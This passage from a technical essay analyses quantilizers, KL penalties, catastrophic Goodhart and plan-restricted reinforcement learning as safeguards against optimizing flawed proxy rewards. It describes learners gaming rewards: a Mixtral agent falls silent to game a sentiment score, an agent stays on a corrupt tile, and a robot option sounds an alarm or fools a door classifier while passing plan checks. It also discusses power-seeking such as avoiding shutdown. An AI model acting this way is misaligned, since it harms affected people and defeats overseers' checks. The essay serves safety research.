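This does not contradict the bound. If every behavior in the top fraction *q* has a cost of *C*, the base policy produces one of them with probability *q*, so its average cost is at least *qC*. Dividing by *q* gives a bound of at least *C*, which is no useful guarantee if *C* is a disaster.

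Quantilization helps when many behaviors score well and do little harm, while a small fraction score slightly better but do a lot of harm. Even then, *q* has to be right. If it is too large, the agent samples mostly mediocre behaviors, and if it is too small, the agent samples only from the harmful fraction. The designer cannot tell where that fraction begins, because the amount of harm is unknown.

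One alternative is to sample from all behaviors whose reward is within some percentage of the maximum. This excludes mediocre behavior but is more likely to select fringe behavior. It also loses the bound, because the base policy may almost never produce behaviors that close to the maximum.

### Quantilizers and power

An agent that seeks power keeps its options open, for instance by avoiding being switched off, because open options are useful for many different goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this tendency extends well beyond maximizers.

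They illustrate the argument with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die, or go right and eventually reach either a cherry or an apple. If a set of rewards makes dying the best outcome, swapping the reward for dying with the reward for either fruit makes survival best. Of the six ways to assign three different rewards to the three outcomes, two favor dying and four favor survival.

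The general theorem uses the same counting argument. Suppose that for every setting of a decision procedure that leads to outcome set *A*, there are *n* rearranged settings that lead to *B*, with no overlaps between them. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to *B* as to *A*. Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure retargetable. It doesn't need to maximize anything, and even an agent that picks among the three outcomes at random survives more often than it dies.

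The same count holds for a quantilizer whose base policy is equally likely to produce any of the three outcomes. With *q* = ½, the quantilizer picks the top-ranked outcome two-thirds of the time and the second-ranked one a third of the time. It is more likely to die than to survive only if dying ranks first, which is true in two of the six possible rankings.

If the base policy instead dies 98 percent of the time and reaches each fruit 1 percent of the time, the same quantilizer can reach each fruit at most 2 percent of the time, so it dies at least 96 percent of the time, whatever the rewards are. A quantilizer is therefore free of power-seeking tendencies only to the extent that the base policy rarely seeks power and *q* is not too small.

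### Two early experiments

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, tested a form of quantilization on a grid of 25 tiles. On one corrupt tile, the agent observed a reward of 1, but the true reward was 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and each empty tile had 0.1. The agent could stay on any tile indefinitely.

Their quantilizing agent has no human demonstrations. It wanders until it has visited every tile, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. (δ is a threshold on the reward, not a fraction like *q*.) The researchers compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action and mostly takes the best one, and with a softmax version, which chooses at random but favors better actions. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps.

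| Goal tiles | Q-learning, true reward | Softmax, true reward | Quantilizing agent, true reward for δ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Expected from an even pick among goal and corrupt tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.38, 0.13, 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.59, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.74, 0.67, 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning stayed on the corrupt tile almost all the time, so it observed an average reward of about 0.92 but received almost no true reward. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agent observed about the same reward and received far more true reward. Its results varied greatly between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile and then stayed on it.

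The results for one goal tile are harder to explain. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles, so an agent that followed the definition would average 0.45 at each threshold. The measured averages are lower and fall steeply as δ rises, by more than chance can account for in 100 runs, so the agent in the experiment evidently did not behave quite as defined.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that if at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, their agent loses at most about 6 percent of the highest possible reward per step in the long run. The proof assumes that well-rewarded states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any of them. Without such conditions, if any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can have a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst possible agent.

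The researchers warn that choosing at random among high-scoring policies isn't enough, because those policies may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. The same problem applies to plans. A robot that picks at random among 50 good plans gains no protection if all 50 use the same harmful shortcut. The researchers' more general agent therefore chooses among policies that earn their rewards in different states. It has to evaluate every policy first, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

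Carey used human demonstrations and three harder tasks. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards forward lean. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey assumes the designer dislikes this trick, so the true reward subtracts a penalty for it.

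Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the top fraction *q* of the recorded games, ranked by proxy reward. Carey describes using values of *q* from 0.125 to 0.5, but he reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The one clear success was at 0.01, which is outside the range he describes.

In all three tasks, the reward maximizer scored well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers beat it on the true reward. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than plain imitation, while larger values of *q* made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation.

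Pinball is the only one of the three tasks in which the proxy can miss harm but not benefits, so the theory offers a guarantee only there. Quantilization probably did poorly on pinball because there was too little data. The top 1 percent of the 380 recorded games is about four games, compared with 38 of Hopper's 3,835 recordings. Carey also notes that his quantilizers have only samples from the base distribution and learn an approximation of the ideal quantilizer, whereas the theorem is about the ideal one. The experiments support using quantilization instead of maximizing a bad proxy, but they are weak evidence that it improves on imitation.

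### The KL penalty

Quantilizers are rare in practice. The usual way to keep a learner close to a base policy is a KL penalty, which developers of language models use when they train a model on human feedback. The learner π maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, D) = \sum_b \pi(b)\,\log\frac{\pi(b)}{D(b)}.$$

*R* is the proxy reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the learner's own behavior. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

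We can work out the best policy exactly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, a paper from 2026 on training language models, gives the standard derivation. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a term λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1 and sets the derivative for each behavior to zero:

$$R(b) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(b)}{D(b)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

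Solving for π(*b*) gives

$$\pi^*(b) = \frac{D(b)\,e^{R(b)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every additional β points of reward multiply a behavior's density ratio by *e*, or about 2.7. Consider the office robot, with a base policy that tosses a coin between door a1 (a return of −93) and door a2 (−300). With β = 100, the odds in favor of a1 become *e*^2.07, or about 8 to 1. With β = 20, they are about 31,000 to 1. A quantilizer cuts the ranking off at one point, whereas a KL-penalized learner tilts the whole distribution toward higher rewards.

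Like a quantilizer, the learner can never adopt a behavior that the base policy gives no probability, because the penalty would be infinite. But a limit on the KL divergence does not limit the largest density ratio. Suppose a harmful behavior has a base probability of one in a billion, and the learner chooses it 1 percent of the time and otherwise acts like the base policy. The density ratio for that behavior is 10 million. The divergence is

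$$0.01 \log(10^7) + 0.99 \log(0.99) \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}.$$

A 0.01-quantilizer can have a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is thirty times the learner's, yet its density ratio never exceeds 100. The learner's ratio reaches 10 million for one behavior, but this hardly affects its divergence, which is an average of log ratios, because the learner seldom chooses that behavior. If all the unknown cost comes from that behavior, however, the learner's average cost is 10 million times the base policy's.

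There is one useful exception. If the rewards all lie within a known range, the formula for the best policy shows that its largest density ratio is at most

$$e^{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})/\beta}.$$

For the two doors, the range is 207 seconds, so β = 100 caps the ratio at about 8. By the same argument as for the quantilizer, the unknown cost is then at most about 8 times the base policy's. This holds for the exact optimum, but a learner that hasn't reached it may exceed the cap even if its divergence is small.

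### Rare, enormous errors in the reward

Without a limit on the reward, the KL penalty can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential *e*^(−*ax*) as *x* grows, so extreme values are rare but not astronomically rare.

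If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold *t* and raising the probability that the reward exceeds it to *c*/*t*, for a fixed *c*. Since every reward beyond the threshold is greater than *t*, this adds about *c* or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly *c*/*t* times the logarithm of the density ratio, which approaches zero under a heavy tail as *t* grows.

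Suppose the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³, and a learner raises its average reward by 10 points by exceeding some threshold more often. With a threshold of 10,000, it must do so once in 1,000 tries, and the divergence is about 0.02 nats. With a threshold of one million, once in 100,000 tries is enough, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats, while the largest density ratio rises from a billion to 10 trillion. If the tail shrank exponentially, as *e*^(−*t*), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

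If the extreme rewards come from errors, these policies have a very high score but roughly the same true utility as the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" is a little misleading, since the result in the theorem is wasted optimization, not necessarily harm. Harm requires something more, such as extreme errors in behavior that is also damaging. Kwa and colleagues add that the weakness remains if the penalty applies to occupancy measures, the shares of time that a policy spends in different states.

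Their theorems also cover quantilizers, though not by name. They describe an agent that picks at random, according to the base policy, among behaviors whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. This is a quantilizer with *q* equal to the base policy's chance of exceeding the threshold. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's expected utility eventually falls back to the base policy's level as the threshold rises, because error makes up nearly all of the selected behaviors' proxy reward. The agent still satisfies the 1/*q* bound on unknown cost, unlike the KL-penalized learner.

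Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty raises the expected utility without limit if the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the utility has no upper limit. They also tested whether scores from real reward models, the networks that predict human ratings of a language model's answers, are light-tailed. On 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, scores from a reward model called Starling looked approximately normal, and a normal distribution is light-tailed. It was less clear whether Starling's scores on random strings of tokens were light-tailed.

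The team also searched for strings with exceptionally high scores. A policy that used the best one 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This is the opposite of the dangerous case, where a tiny divergence brings a huge gain, but the search could not cover every possible string. Even if scores are light-tailed, the good result also requires errors to be independent of true quality, a condition that real reward models seem to violate. Earlier work by others found that strong optimization of such models reduces true quality, and Kwa's team suspect that the errors favor features people dislike.

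A designer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward. The office robot's five-minute limit does this, since no trip can score below −300 or above 0. But a cap can misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its rewards are capped, a ruinous loss scores the same as a large one.

### When the base policy is an imitation

So far the base policy has been the trusted source itself. In practice it is usually a model trained to imitate that source, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this weakens the constraint.

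Suppose a person would never do a certain thing, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The imitator is still excellent, since the KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only about 0.001. A learner that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never would. Training an imitator makes the divergence from the person to the imitator small, but safety depends on the divergence from the learner to the person.

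A learner that seeks reward can exploit this gap systematically. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, with more weight on simpler ones. Each hypothesis has a variant that predicts the same behavior until some unprecedented event, and reward-maximizing behavior from then on. Past data fit both equally well, and the variant needs only a little more code, so the imitator must give it meaningful weight.

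If the additional code takes 20 bits, the variants together keep at least about a millionth of the total weight. A learner can then switch to maximizing reward after the event for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, however carefully the people in the training data behaved. More data helps very little. It makes the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

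Another experiment tested for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. Mixtral also played the student. The reward was an automatic sentiment model's score for how positive the student's replies were.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which was worth half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget at the start, establishing a pattern of silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral's over the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time.

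A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people being imitated. The experiment shows a learner finding a simple behavior to which its base model should have assigned a very low probability, and drawing on its budget for that behavior only once. It does not confirm the entire theory, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

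When the team made the conversations longer but kept the total budget the same, silence was at least as frequent as before, even though the budget per word had fallen. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over an episode, not the average per step.

Replacing KL with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability you have to move to turn one policy into the other, and it counts probability moved to a bizarre behavior the same as probability moved to an ordinary one. Under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

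A quantilizer has the same difficulty when its base policy is a learned imitator of a person. Its harm is at most 1/*q* times the imitator's, but the imitator may do harmful things that the person never did. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

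If the set includes a correct model of the person, this imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action. Any limit on divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. The quantilizer's bound also holds relative to the person, because 1/*q* times the imitator's probability is at most 1/*q* times the person's. The agent asks for help less often over time.

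The ideal version would take far too much computation to run, and the researchers had no practical substitute to test. They mention approximating it with a collection of separately trained models. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the collection covers every plausible account of what the person would do.

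## Measuring how much choice a plan leaves the learner

To compare a plan with quantilization or a KL penalty, we have to pair the plan with a base policy and find how large the learner's density ratio relative to that policy can get. In the simplest case, a learner that maximizes reward within a plan is a quantilizer.

### When a maximizer is also a quantilizer

Suppose a plan leaves the learner *N* behaviors, and the base policy picks each of them with probability 1/*N*. After enough training, the learner always chooses the behavior *b*\* with the highest proxy reward. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N* does exactly the same, because the top behavior alone covers a base probability of 1/*N*. (If two behaviors tie for first place, we assume that both agents break the tie in the same way.)

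The quantilizer's bound therefore applies, and the learner causes at most *N* times as much harm as the average behavior in the sanctioned set. We can also prove this directly. Unknown costs are never negative, so no single behavior can cost more than all *N* of them together:

$$c(b^*) \;\le\; \sum_{b} c(b) \;=\; N \times \text{average cost}.$$

If ten permitted routes have an average unknown cost of 1 second, the unknown cost of the learner's favorite route is at most 10 seconds. It is 10 seconds if that route, the quickest, does all the harm.

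A rule that only forbids behaviors can work like a limit on how often the learner chooses each one, provided it forbids enough. When few behaviors remain, even a learner that picks the same one every time stays close to an even choice among them. If a learner takes its favorite of 72 routes 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random among all 72, this continued exploration lowers the density ratio only from 72 to about 58.

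This case also avoids the main weakness of the KL penalty, which is that a small divergence can accompany an enormous density ratio. The KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest density ratio are both Rényi divergences, of order 1 and infinite order respectively (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*). Rényi divergence generally grows with the order. But if a policy is the base policy restricted to some set, with the proportions inside the set unchanged, the divergence at every order equals minus the logarithm of the set's base probability. A maximizer with 72 equally likely routes restricts the base policy to a single route, so both measures give log 72, or about 4.3 nats.

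People rarely use all routes equally often, however. With an uneven base policy, the maximizer is still a quantilizer, but *q* is now the base probability of whichever behavior it settles on. The bound on its harm becomes 1/*D*(*b*\*) times the base policy's average, and *N* no longer appears in it. Consider a plan that permits three routes:

| Route | Base probability | Bound on harm, as a multiple of the base policy's average |
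|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 90% | 1.1 |
| Side corridor | 9.9% | 10 |
| Storeroom | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A designer who doesn't know which route will be quickest can guarantee only the factor of 1,000. The rarest of *N* behaviors can't have a base probability above 1/*N*, so a guarantee made before training can't be better than a factor of *N*, which the even base policy achieves. If people never go through the storeroom, Carey's theorem on behavior outside the demonstrations applies and there is no finite factor.

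### Choice measured in bits

We can also express the learner's freedom in bits. A choice between two equally likely behaviors is one bit, and each doubling of the number of behaviors adds another bit, so a choice among *N* equally likely behaviors is log₂ *N* bits.

This links plans to a more general argument about agents with limited output. A perfect optimizer that has to describe its strategy in at most *n* bits performs as well as a 2^(−*n*)-quantilizer, and vice versa, up to a small constant number of bits.

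The quantilizer can do as well because there are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) descriptions of at most *n* bits, so the best one makes up more than 1/2^(*n*+1) of the list. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1/2^(*n*+1) of a uniform distribution over the list must therefore pick the best strategy or one that is equally good. If the base policy also includes strategies with longer descriptions, the argument still works as long as the short ones keep a fixed share of the probability, but the quantilizer needs a few more bits.

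For the other direction, a short program can generate a long, random-looking list of strategies in the proportions of the base policy. About one in 2^*n* of them is in the top 2^(−*n*) fraction, and the optimizer only has to output the program and the position of the first such strategy. The chance that none appears among the first 8 × 2^*n* entries is about *e*^(−8), or one in 3,000. The position therefore almost always fits into *n* + 3 bits, and the program adds a constant number of bits.

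A plan-restricted learner is an optimizer with limited output. The planner supplies a list of plans, and the learner outputs only the number of the plan to follow. Because the list is finite and the designer can write it down, no bits beyond that number are needed. The learner is exactly equivalent to an output-limited optimizer when the base policy is uniform.

One could take this equivalence as a point against quantilizers, because restricting what a powerful AI can output is an old safety proposal with well-known problems. A short output can have large effects. For example, one bit is enough to do harm if the list has two entries and one of them is to drive through the crowd. But the equivalence concerns performance, and the number of bits limits only how far the learner can depart from the average of its list. Whether that is reassuring depends on what is on the list and who put it there.

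### The plans in DARLING's grid

The grid experiment by Leonetti and colleagues gives enough figures to try out the measure. The only plan of the shortest length is ten moves north, through the door. No plan has 11 moves, and 71 have 12. The choice among these 72 plans amounts to log₂ 72, or about 6.2 bits. If all 72 are equally likely under the base policy, a learner that always takes the best one is a quantilizer with a *q* of 1/72, or about 0.014, and its unknown cost is at most 72 times the average. Leonetti and colleagues published only the counts. The values in bits and *q* are calculated here and assume an even base policy, for which the experiment offers no evidence.

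The sanctioned set also differs in size from the 72 plans counted. The researchers counted the plans before filtering out redundant ones, and their count omits plans with 14 moves. With μ at 1.5, DARLING accepts plans of up to 15 moves, but every plan has an even number of moves because each move changes the agent's row or column by one and the goal lies ten rows due north of the start. There are probably many more 14-move plans than the 71 with 12 moves, because there are many more ways to fit four detour moves into a route than two. The merged partial policy also permits combinations that appear in no single plan. If the final set contained 1,000 routes, the choice would be worth 10 bits instead of 6.2, and the bound on harm would rise much more steeply, from 72 times the average to 1,000 times.

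The other published figures describe the partial policy, under which the agent can reach 53 of the 400 squares and has 106 of the 1,526 moves available, or about 7 percent. This is a share of single moves, whereas a quantilizer's *q* is a share of the base policy's probability over whole trips, so the 7 percent should not be read as a value of *q*. Whether a plan deletes 7 percent of the moves or 93 percent, it could keep everything that people normally do or none of it. The figures do show how much the plan narrows each decision, from an average of almost four moves per square in the full grid to two per reachable square.

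The result also depends heavily on the base policy. If the base policy moves at random, with four moves available at nearly every square, it starts with ten moves north about once in a million trips, since 4^10 is about a million. Relative to that policy, the shortest plan comes to about 20 bits, and the bound on harm is a million times the base policy's average. Another natural base policy is a robot that stands still until somebody steers it, which makes the density ratio of any movement infinite. The same learner following the same plan can therefore have a factor of 72, a million or infinity, depending on the base policy. A designer who claims that a plan leaves "only six bits" of choice has to name the base policy as well.

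### Checked sets and trusted averages

None of this matters if someone has checked every behavior in the sanctioned set, because the worst behavior then bounds the harm, however hard the learner optimizes. If an inspector checks all 72 plans and finds that none delays anyone by more than 3 seconds, then the learner's delay to anyone is also at most 3 seconds, and we don't need a base policy or a density ratio to bound it.

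More often, people can vouch for a class of actions only on average. Demski and Garrabrant think part of quantilization's appeal is that a designer can specify a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it. They compare the class to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick will very likely be good, but an agent that optimizes as hard as it can might choose only among bad ones.

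A designer may have some of each kind of evidence. If no sanctioned behavior costs more than *C*, and the average over *N* equally likely behaviors is *k*, then

$$\text{learner's unknown cost} \;\le\; \min(C,\; N k).$$

With few plans, a full check may be easier than a good estimate of the average. A full check can also be practical with many plans if every harm comes from a single move, such as driving over a freshly painted floor. The inspector then needs to check only the moves that the partial policy lists (106 in the grid). This covers every route that combines those moves, including routes in no accepted plan, but not harms that require several moves together, such as leaving two fire doors open at once.

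The planner can do part of the checking itself. The logic programming that Leonetti and colleagues used accepts constraints on whole plans as part of the goal, such as a rule that the agent may not be in the same square twice. A designer could similarly add a rule that keeps the robot out of a certain room, and every plan the planner returned would then obey that rule in the model. This works only for hazards that the designer has thought of and that the model has facts about, so it cannot rule out unknown costs.

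A plan computed from an incomplete model therefore supplies neither kind of safety by itself. DARLING's designers describe their model as only partially trusted, and they use it to narrow the learning problem, not to solve it. They require that whenever the model permits an action, the robot can carry it out in the corresponding real situation, but a feasible action can still cause harm. If their planner were as optimistic about people as it is about doors, it would assume every corridor was empty until the robot saw somebody in it.

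As for the average, Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions are supposed to come from, how anyone would estimate the expected error, and how to select an acceptable level of risk. If the designer does have an estimate *k* and can tolerate an expected cost of *r*, their rule is to set *q* to *k*/*r*. For a plan with equally likely behaviors, the same rule limits how many it may permit:

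$$N \le \frac{r}{k}.$$

If the average cost is 1 second and the designer can accept 20 seconds, the plan may leave at most 20 behaviors, so the 72 in the grid would be too many. Demski and Garrabrant worry that the risk level gives designers a setting that appears to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. DARLING's μ is a similar setting, since a higher value may let the learner earn more reward but also increases *N*.

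Nobody knows how to write down a trusted distribution, so Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests training a model on what people do and then conditioning it on the task. With a language model, the prompt could state that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish the task. Jermyn points out that the model might then imitate someone who merely believes he is good.

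For a robot, the equivalent would be to record people steering it and count how often they follow each sanctioned plan. Rare plans are hard to measure this way. If nobody uses a certain plan in 1,000 recorded trips, we can be 95 percent confident that its base probability is below 0.3 percent. A learner that settles on that plan would then raise its probability by a factor of at least 330, and the recordings put no upper limit on the factor. A designer could drop all such plans from the set. STAR-MAX, an earlier method that Leonetti and colleagues mention, does something similar with states. It confines the learner to a set of states, which it can learn from a demonstration. This keeps the learner in states that people have visited, but the set doesn't record how often they visited each one.

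### Planning is already selection

The calculations for the 72 plans assumed a base policy that covers only sanctioned behavior. Trusted people also do many things that a planner would never include, such as stopping to talk or taking a longer route out of habit. Suppose they produce a sanctioned behavior on a fraction *p* of their trips. If we discard all other trips and keep the relative proportions of the sanctioned behaviors, each one becomes 1/*p* times as likely as before. Van Erven and Harremoës analyze this kind of restriction to a set, and the Rényi divergence from the original distribution is log(1/*p*) for every order. The plan therefore applies optimization pressure before the learner receives any reward.

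If an agent then quantilizes inside the sanctioned set, the two factors multiply. The base probability of a behavior inside the set is *D*(*b*)/*p*, and the quantilizer raises it by at most a factor of 1/*q*:

$$Q(b) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{D(b)}{p} \;=\; \frac{D(b)}{pq}.$$

With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.1, the factor is 50 × 10 = 500, so compared with what people actually do, the agent has the guarantee of a 0.002-quantilizer. A designer who looked only at the last stage would describe it as a 0.1-quantilizer that does at most ten times the base policy's harm.

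For an agent that maximizes inside the set, the total is still 1/*D*(*b*\*), but we can now see how much of it comes from the planner. In the grid example, with random movement as the base policy, the ten-move plan has a probability of about one in a million, and the 71 twelve-move plans add about four in a million. So *p* is roughly five in a million, and the restriction to these 72 plans already contributes a factor of about 200,000. The ten-move plan makes up about a fifth of the remaining probability, so a learner that settles on it adds only a factor of five. In bits, the planner accounts for nearly 18 of the 20, so a measure that began after planning would miss almost all of the selection.

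The factor 1/*p* describes the worst case, and the actual outcome may be much better. People might avoid one route only because they don't know about it, and another because it leads through somebody's private office. If the model has no fact for private offices, the planner will treat the two routes alike, and a route's low base probability will be the only sign that something may be wrong with it.

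The designer can avoid the factor of 1/*p* in the bound by measuring harm inside the sanctioned set. Suppose the unknown harm averages 1 second over all the trips people take. With *p* = 0.02, the average over sanctioned trips alone could be as high as 50 seconds. The designer could ask trusted people to choose freely among the sanctioned plans and measure the harm that results. If it averages 2 seconds, those trips can serve as the base policy, and a 0.1-quantilizer inside the set causes at most 20 seconds of expected harm, compared with a bound of 500 seconds without the measurement. The measurement has to include the harms that the reward leaves out, so it needs observers who would notice them or complaints from the people affected.

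In practice, small values of *p* are more likely with planning than with quantilization. The simple way to quantilize is to draw about 1/*q* samples from the base policy and keep the best. Jermyn counts this as a drawback, because the computation grows in proportion to 1/*q* while the gain is only log(1/*q*) bits, but it also keeps designers from choosing an extreme *q*. Planning doesn't have this limit. Someone sampling random moves in the grid would need around 200,000 attempts to hit one of the 72 plans, whereas the planner derives them from the model. It can just as easily return a plan that trusted people would produce once in a billion trips.

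Jermyn describes a similar effect in language models. Prompting a model to write as an extremely capable person, instead of a good one, makes its output more useful but also raises the odds of a bad outcome. This happens even with a single sample, before any ranking of outputs. His example is a model that writes as a biologist whose very beneficial invention turns out to make engineered pandemics more likely.

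### When the restriction counts as mild

The count of plans can support a guarantee like the quantilizer's if the sanctioned set is small and there is good evidence about the average harm within it. How small the set must be depends on that average, through the limit *r*/*k*. If the base policy makes some behaviors more likely than others, the guarantee also requires that no permitted behavior be too rare under that policy. The count must include everything the learner may do by the end of training, so a count taken at the start can be too low for DARLING, whose set can grow during training.

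To treat each plan as one behavior, we also have to assume that it is carried out in the same way whether the learner or the base policy chose it. The bound then extends to everything that follows from the choice, by a result that van Erven and Harremoës call data processing. When two distributions pass through the same random process, the divergence between them cannot increase, at any order. For the largest density ratio, this means that if the learner chooses each plan at most 72 times as often as the base policy does, every consequence of the choice is also at most 72 times as likely. If the robot bumps into someone on one trip in 10,000 when it picks plans at random, it does so on at most 72 trips in 10,000 when it always follows its preferred plan, even if nobody thought of collisions when designing the reward.

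The proof fails if the learner also trains the process that carries out the plan. In the grid there is nothing to train, because the agent can move one square north in only one way. But an option such as "open the door" contains an entire policy, which reward can shape. A plan that permits only one sequence of such options has an *N* of 1, which counts as no choice, even though training can still change how the agent carries out each option.

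## What happens when each plan step is optimized freely

An option for "open the door" succeeds once the door is open, and the planner needs to know nothing else about it. This keeps planning fast, but it also leaves a learner that trains the option free to choose how to open the door, and counting the possible plans doesn't capture that freedom.

### One symbolic state, many real ones

A domain model can describe many real situations with the same list of facts. "The robot faces a1 and a1 is open" is true of a quiet corridor and of one where people are covering their ears. The planner treats these as the same state, so it has no basis for preferring a way of opening the door that leads to the quiet one.

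In SPOTTER, Sarathy and colleagues' system for extending a model, each action has a list of effects and a list of static facts, which the action should not change. A step is complete when all the effects hold and every static fact has the same value as at the start. This is stricter than checking the effects alone, but neither list can include a harm that the model has no fact for. The test also compares only the start and end of the step, so a robot that cuts through a meeting on its way to a door will pass, even if the model has a fact for being in the meeting room. Some facts are on neither list. For example, after the agent puts an object down, the model leaves it unknown whether the object now blocks a door.

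In SPOTTER, hand-written programs carry out the original actions, so these gaps matter mainly for the actions the agent learns. They matter much more in a system that trains every step. If an option is rewarded for reaching the listed effects quickly, training pushes it toward the quickest way, even if that way exploits something the test doesn't check.

Yang and colleagues use the example of an agent pushing a door open to explain how PEORL turns symbolic steps into options. The step "push" can use any of several levels of force, and they note that the agent needs the right one to open the door without damaging it. The symbolic model represents only the agent's position, whether the door is active and whether it is open. Every push that opens the door therefore leads to the same symbolic state, even if it breaks a hinge, so the agent can learn to be gentle only from the reward.

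A learner may also find ways to make a fact appear true. In practice, the system may use a trained classifier to decide whether the door is open (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022, *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*). An option rewarded when the classifier reports "open" could learn to park the robot at an angle from which a closed door looks open. The next step, driving through the door, would expose the mistake, but only after the option had received its reward. If the misread fact were the goal itself, no later step would expose it.

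*Using Abstract Models of Behaviours to Automatically Generate Reinforcement Learning Hierarchies* (Ryan, 2002) presents an early example of learning inside plan steps. According to Leonetti and colleagues, Ryan's system learned both which symbolic operator to run and the behavior inside each operator. Yang and colleagues instead describe its symbolic actions as matching the agent's basic actions one to one, which would leave nothing to learn inside a step. The title's reference to abstract models of behaviors fits Leonetti and colleagues' account better.

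### A robot that learns to open doors

DARLING's robot has no such freedom at a door, because it always shows the same request for 30 seconds. Suppose a designer replaces this fixed behavior with a learned option and rewards it for speed. The base policy is a trusted operator who controls the robot remotely and opens doors in three ways. The numbers are invented.

| Way of opening the door | Base probability | Time | Unknown cost |
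|---|---|---|---|
| One polite request | 0.900 | 20 s | 0 |
| Repeated requests | 0.099 | 12 s | 1 |
| Blaring alarm | 0.001 | 5 s | 100 |

The average unknown cost under the base policy is

$$0.900 \times 0 + 0.099 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 = 0.199.$$

Sounding the alarm is the fastest way past a closed door, so a fully trained option does it at every one. The unknown cost rises to 100 per door, about 500 times the operator's average cost. The density ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the general bound allows a cost of up to 199. The actual cost is about half that because repeated requests account for about half of the operator's average cost.

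The robot still follows its plan, since the door is closed before the step, as the precondition requires, and open afterwards, as the effect requires. If the plan permits only this one sequence of steps, the measure that counts plans gives zero bits of choice, but the choice within the step amounts to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A record of the symbolic steps would match a polite robot's except for the shorter times, so an inspector who checks only whether the robot follows its plan will find nothing wrong.

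The designer probably wanted some improvement. If one unit of unknown cost is as bad as one second of delay, the total is 20 for a polite request, 13 for repeated requests and 105 for the alarm. Repeated requests, which are slightly pushier than the operator usually is, would therefore be best, but training for speed selects the alarm, the worst of the three. A limit on the density ratio within the step, such as a quantilizer's, would prevent this, but the plan does not include one.

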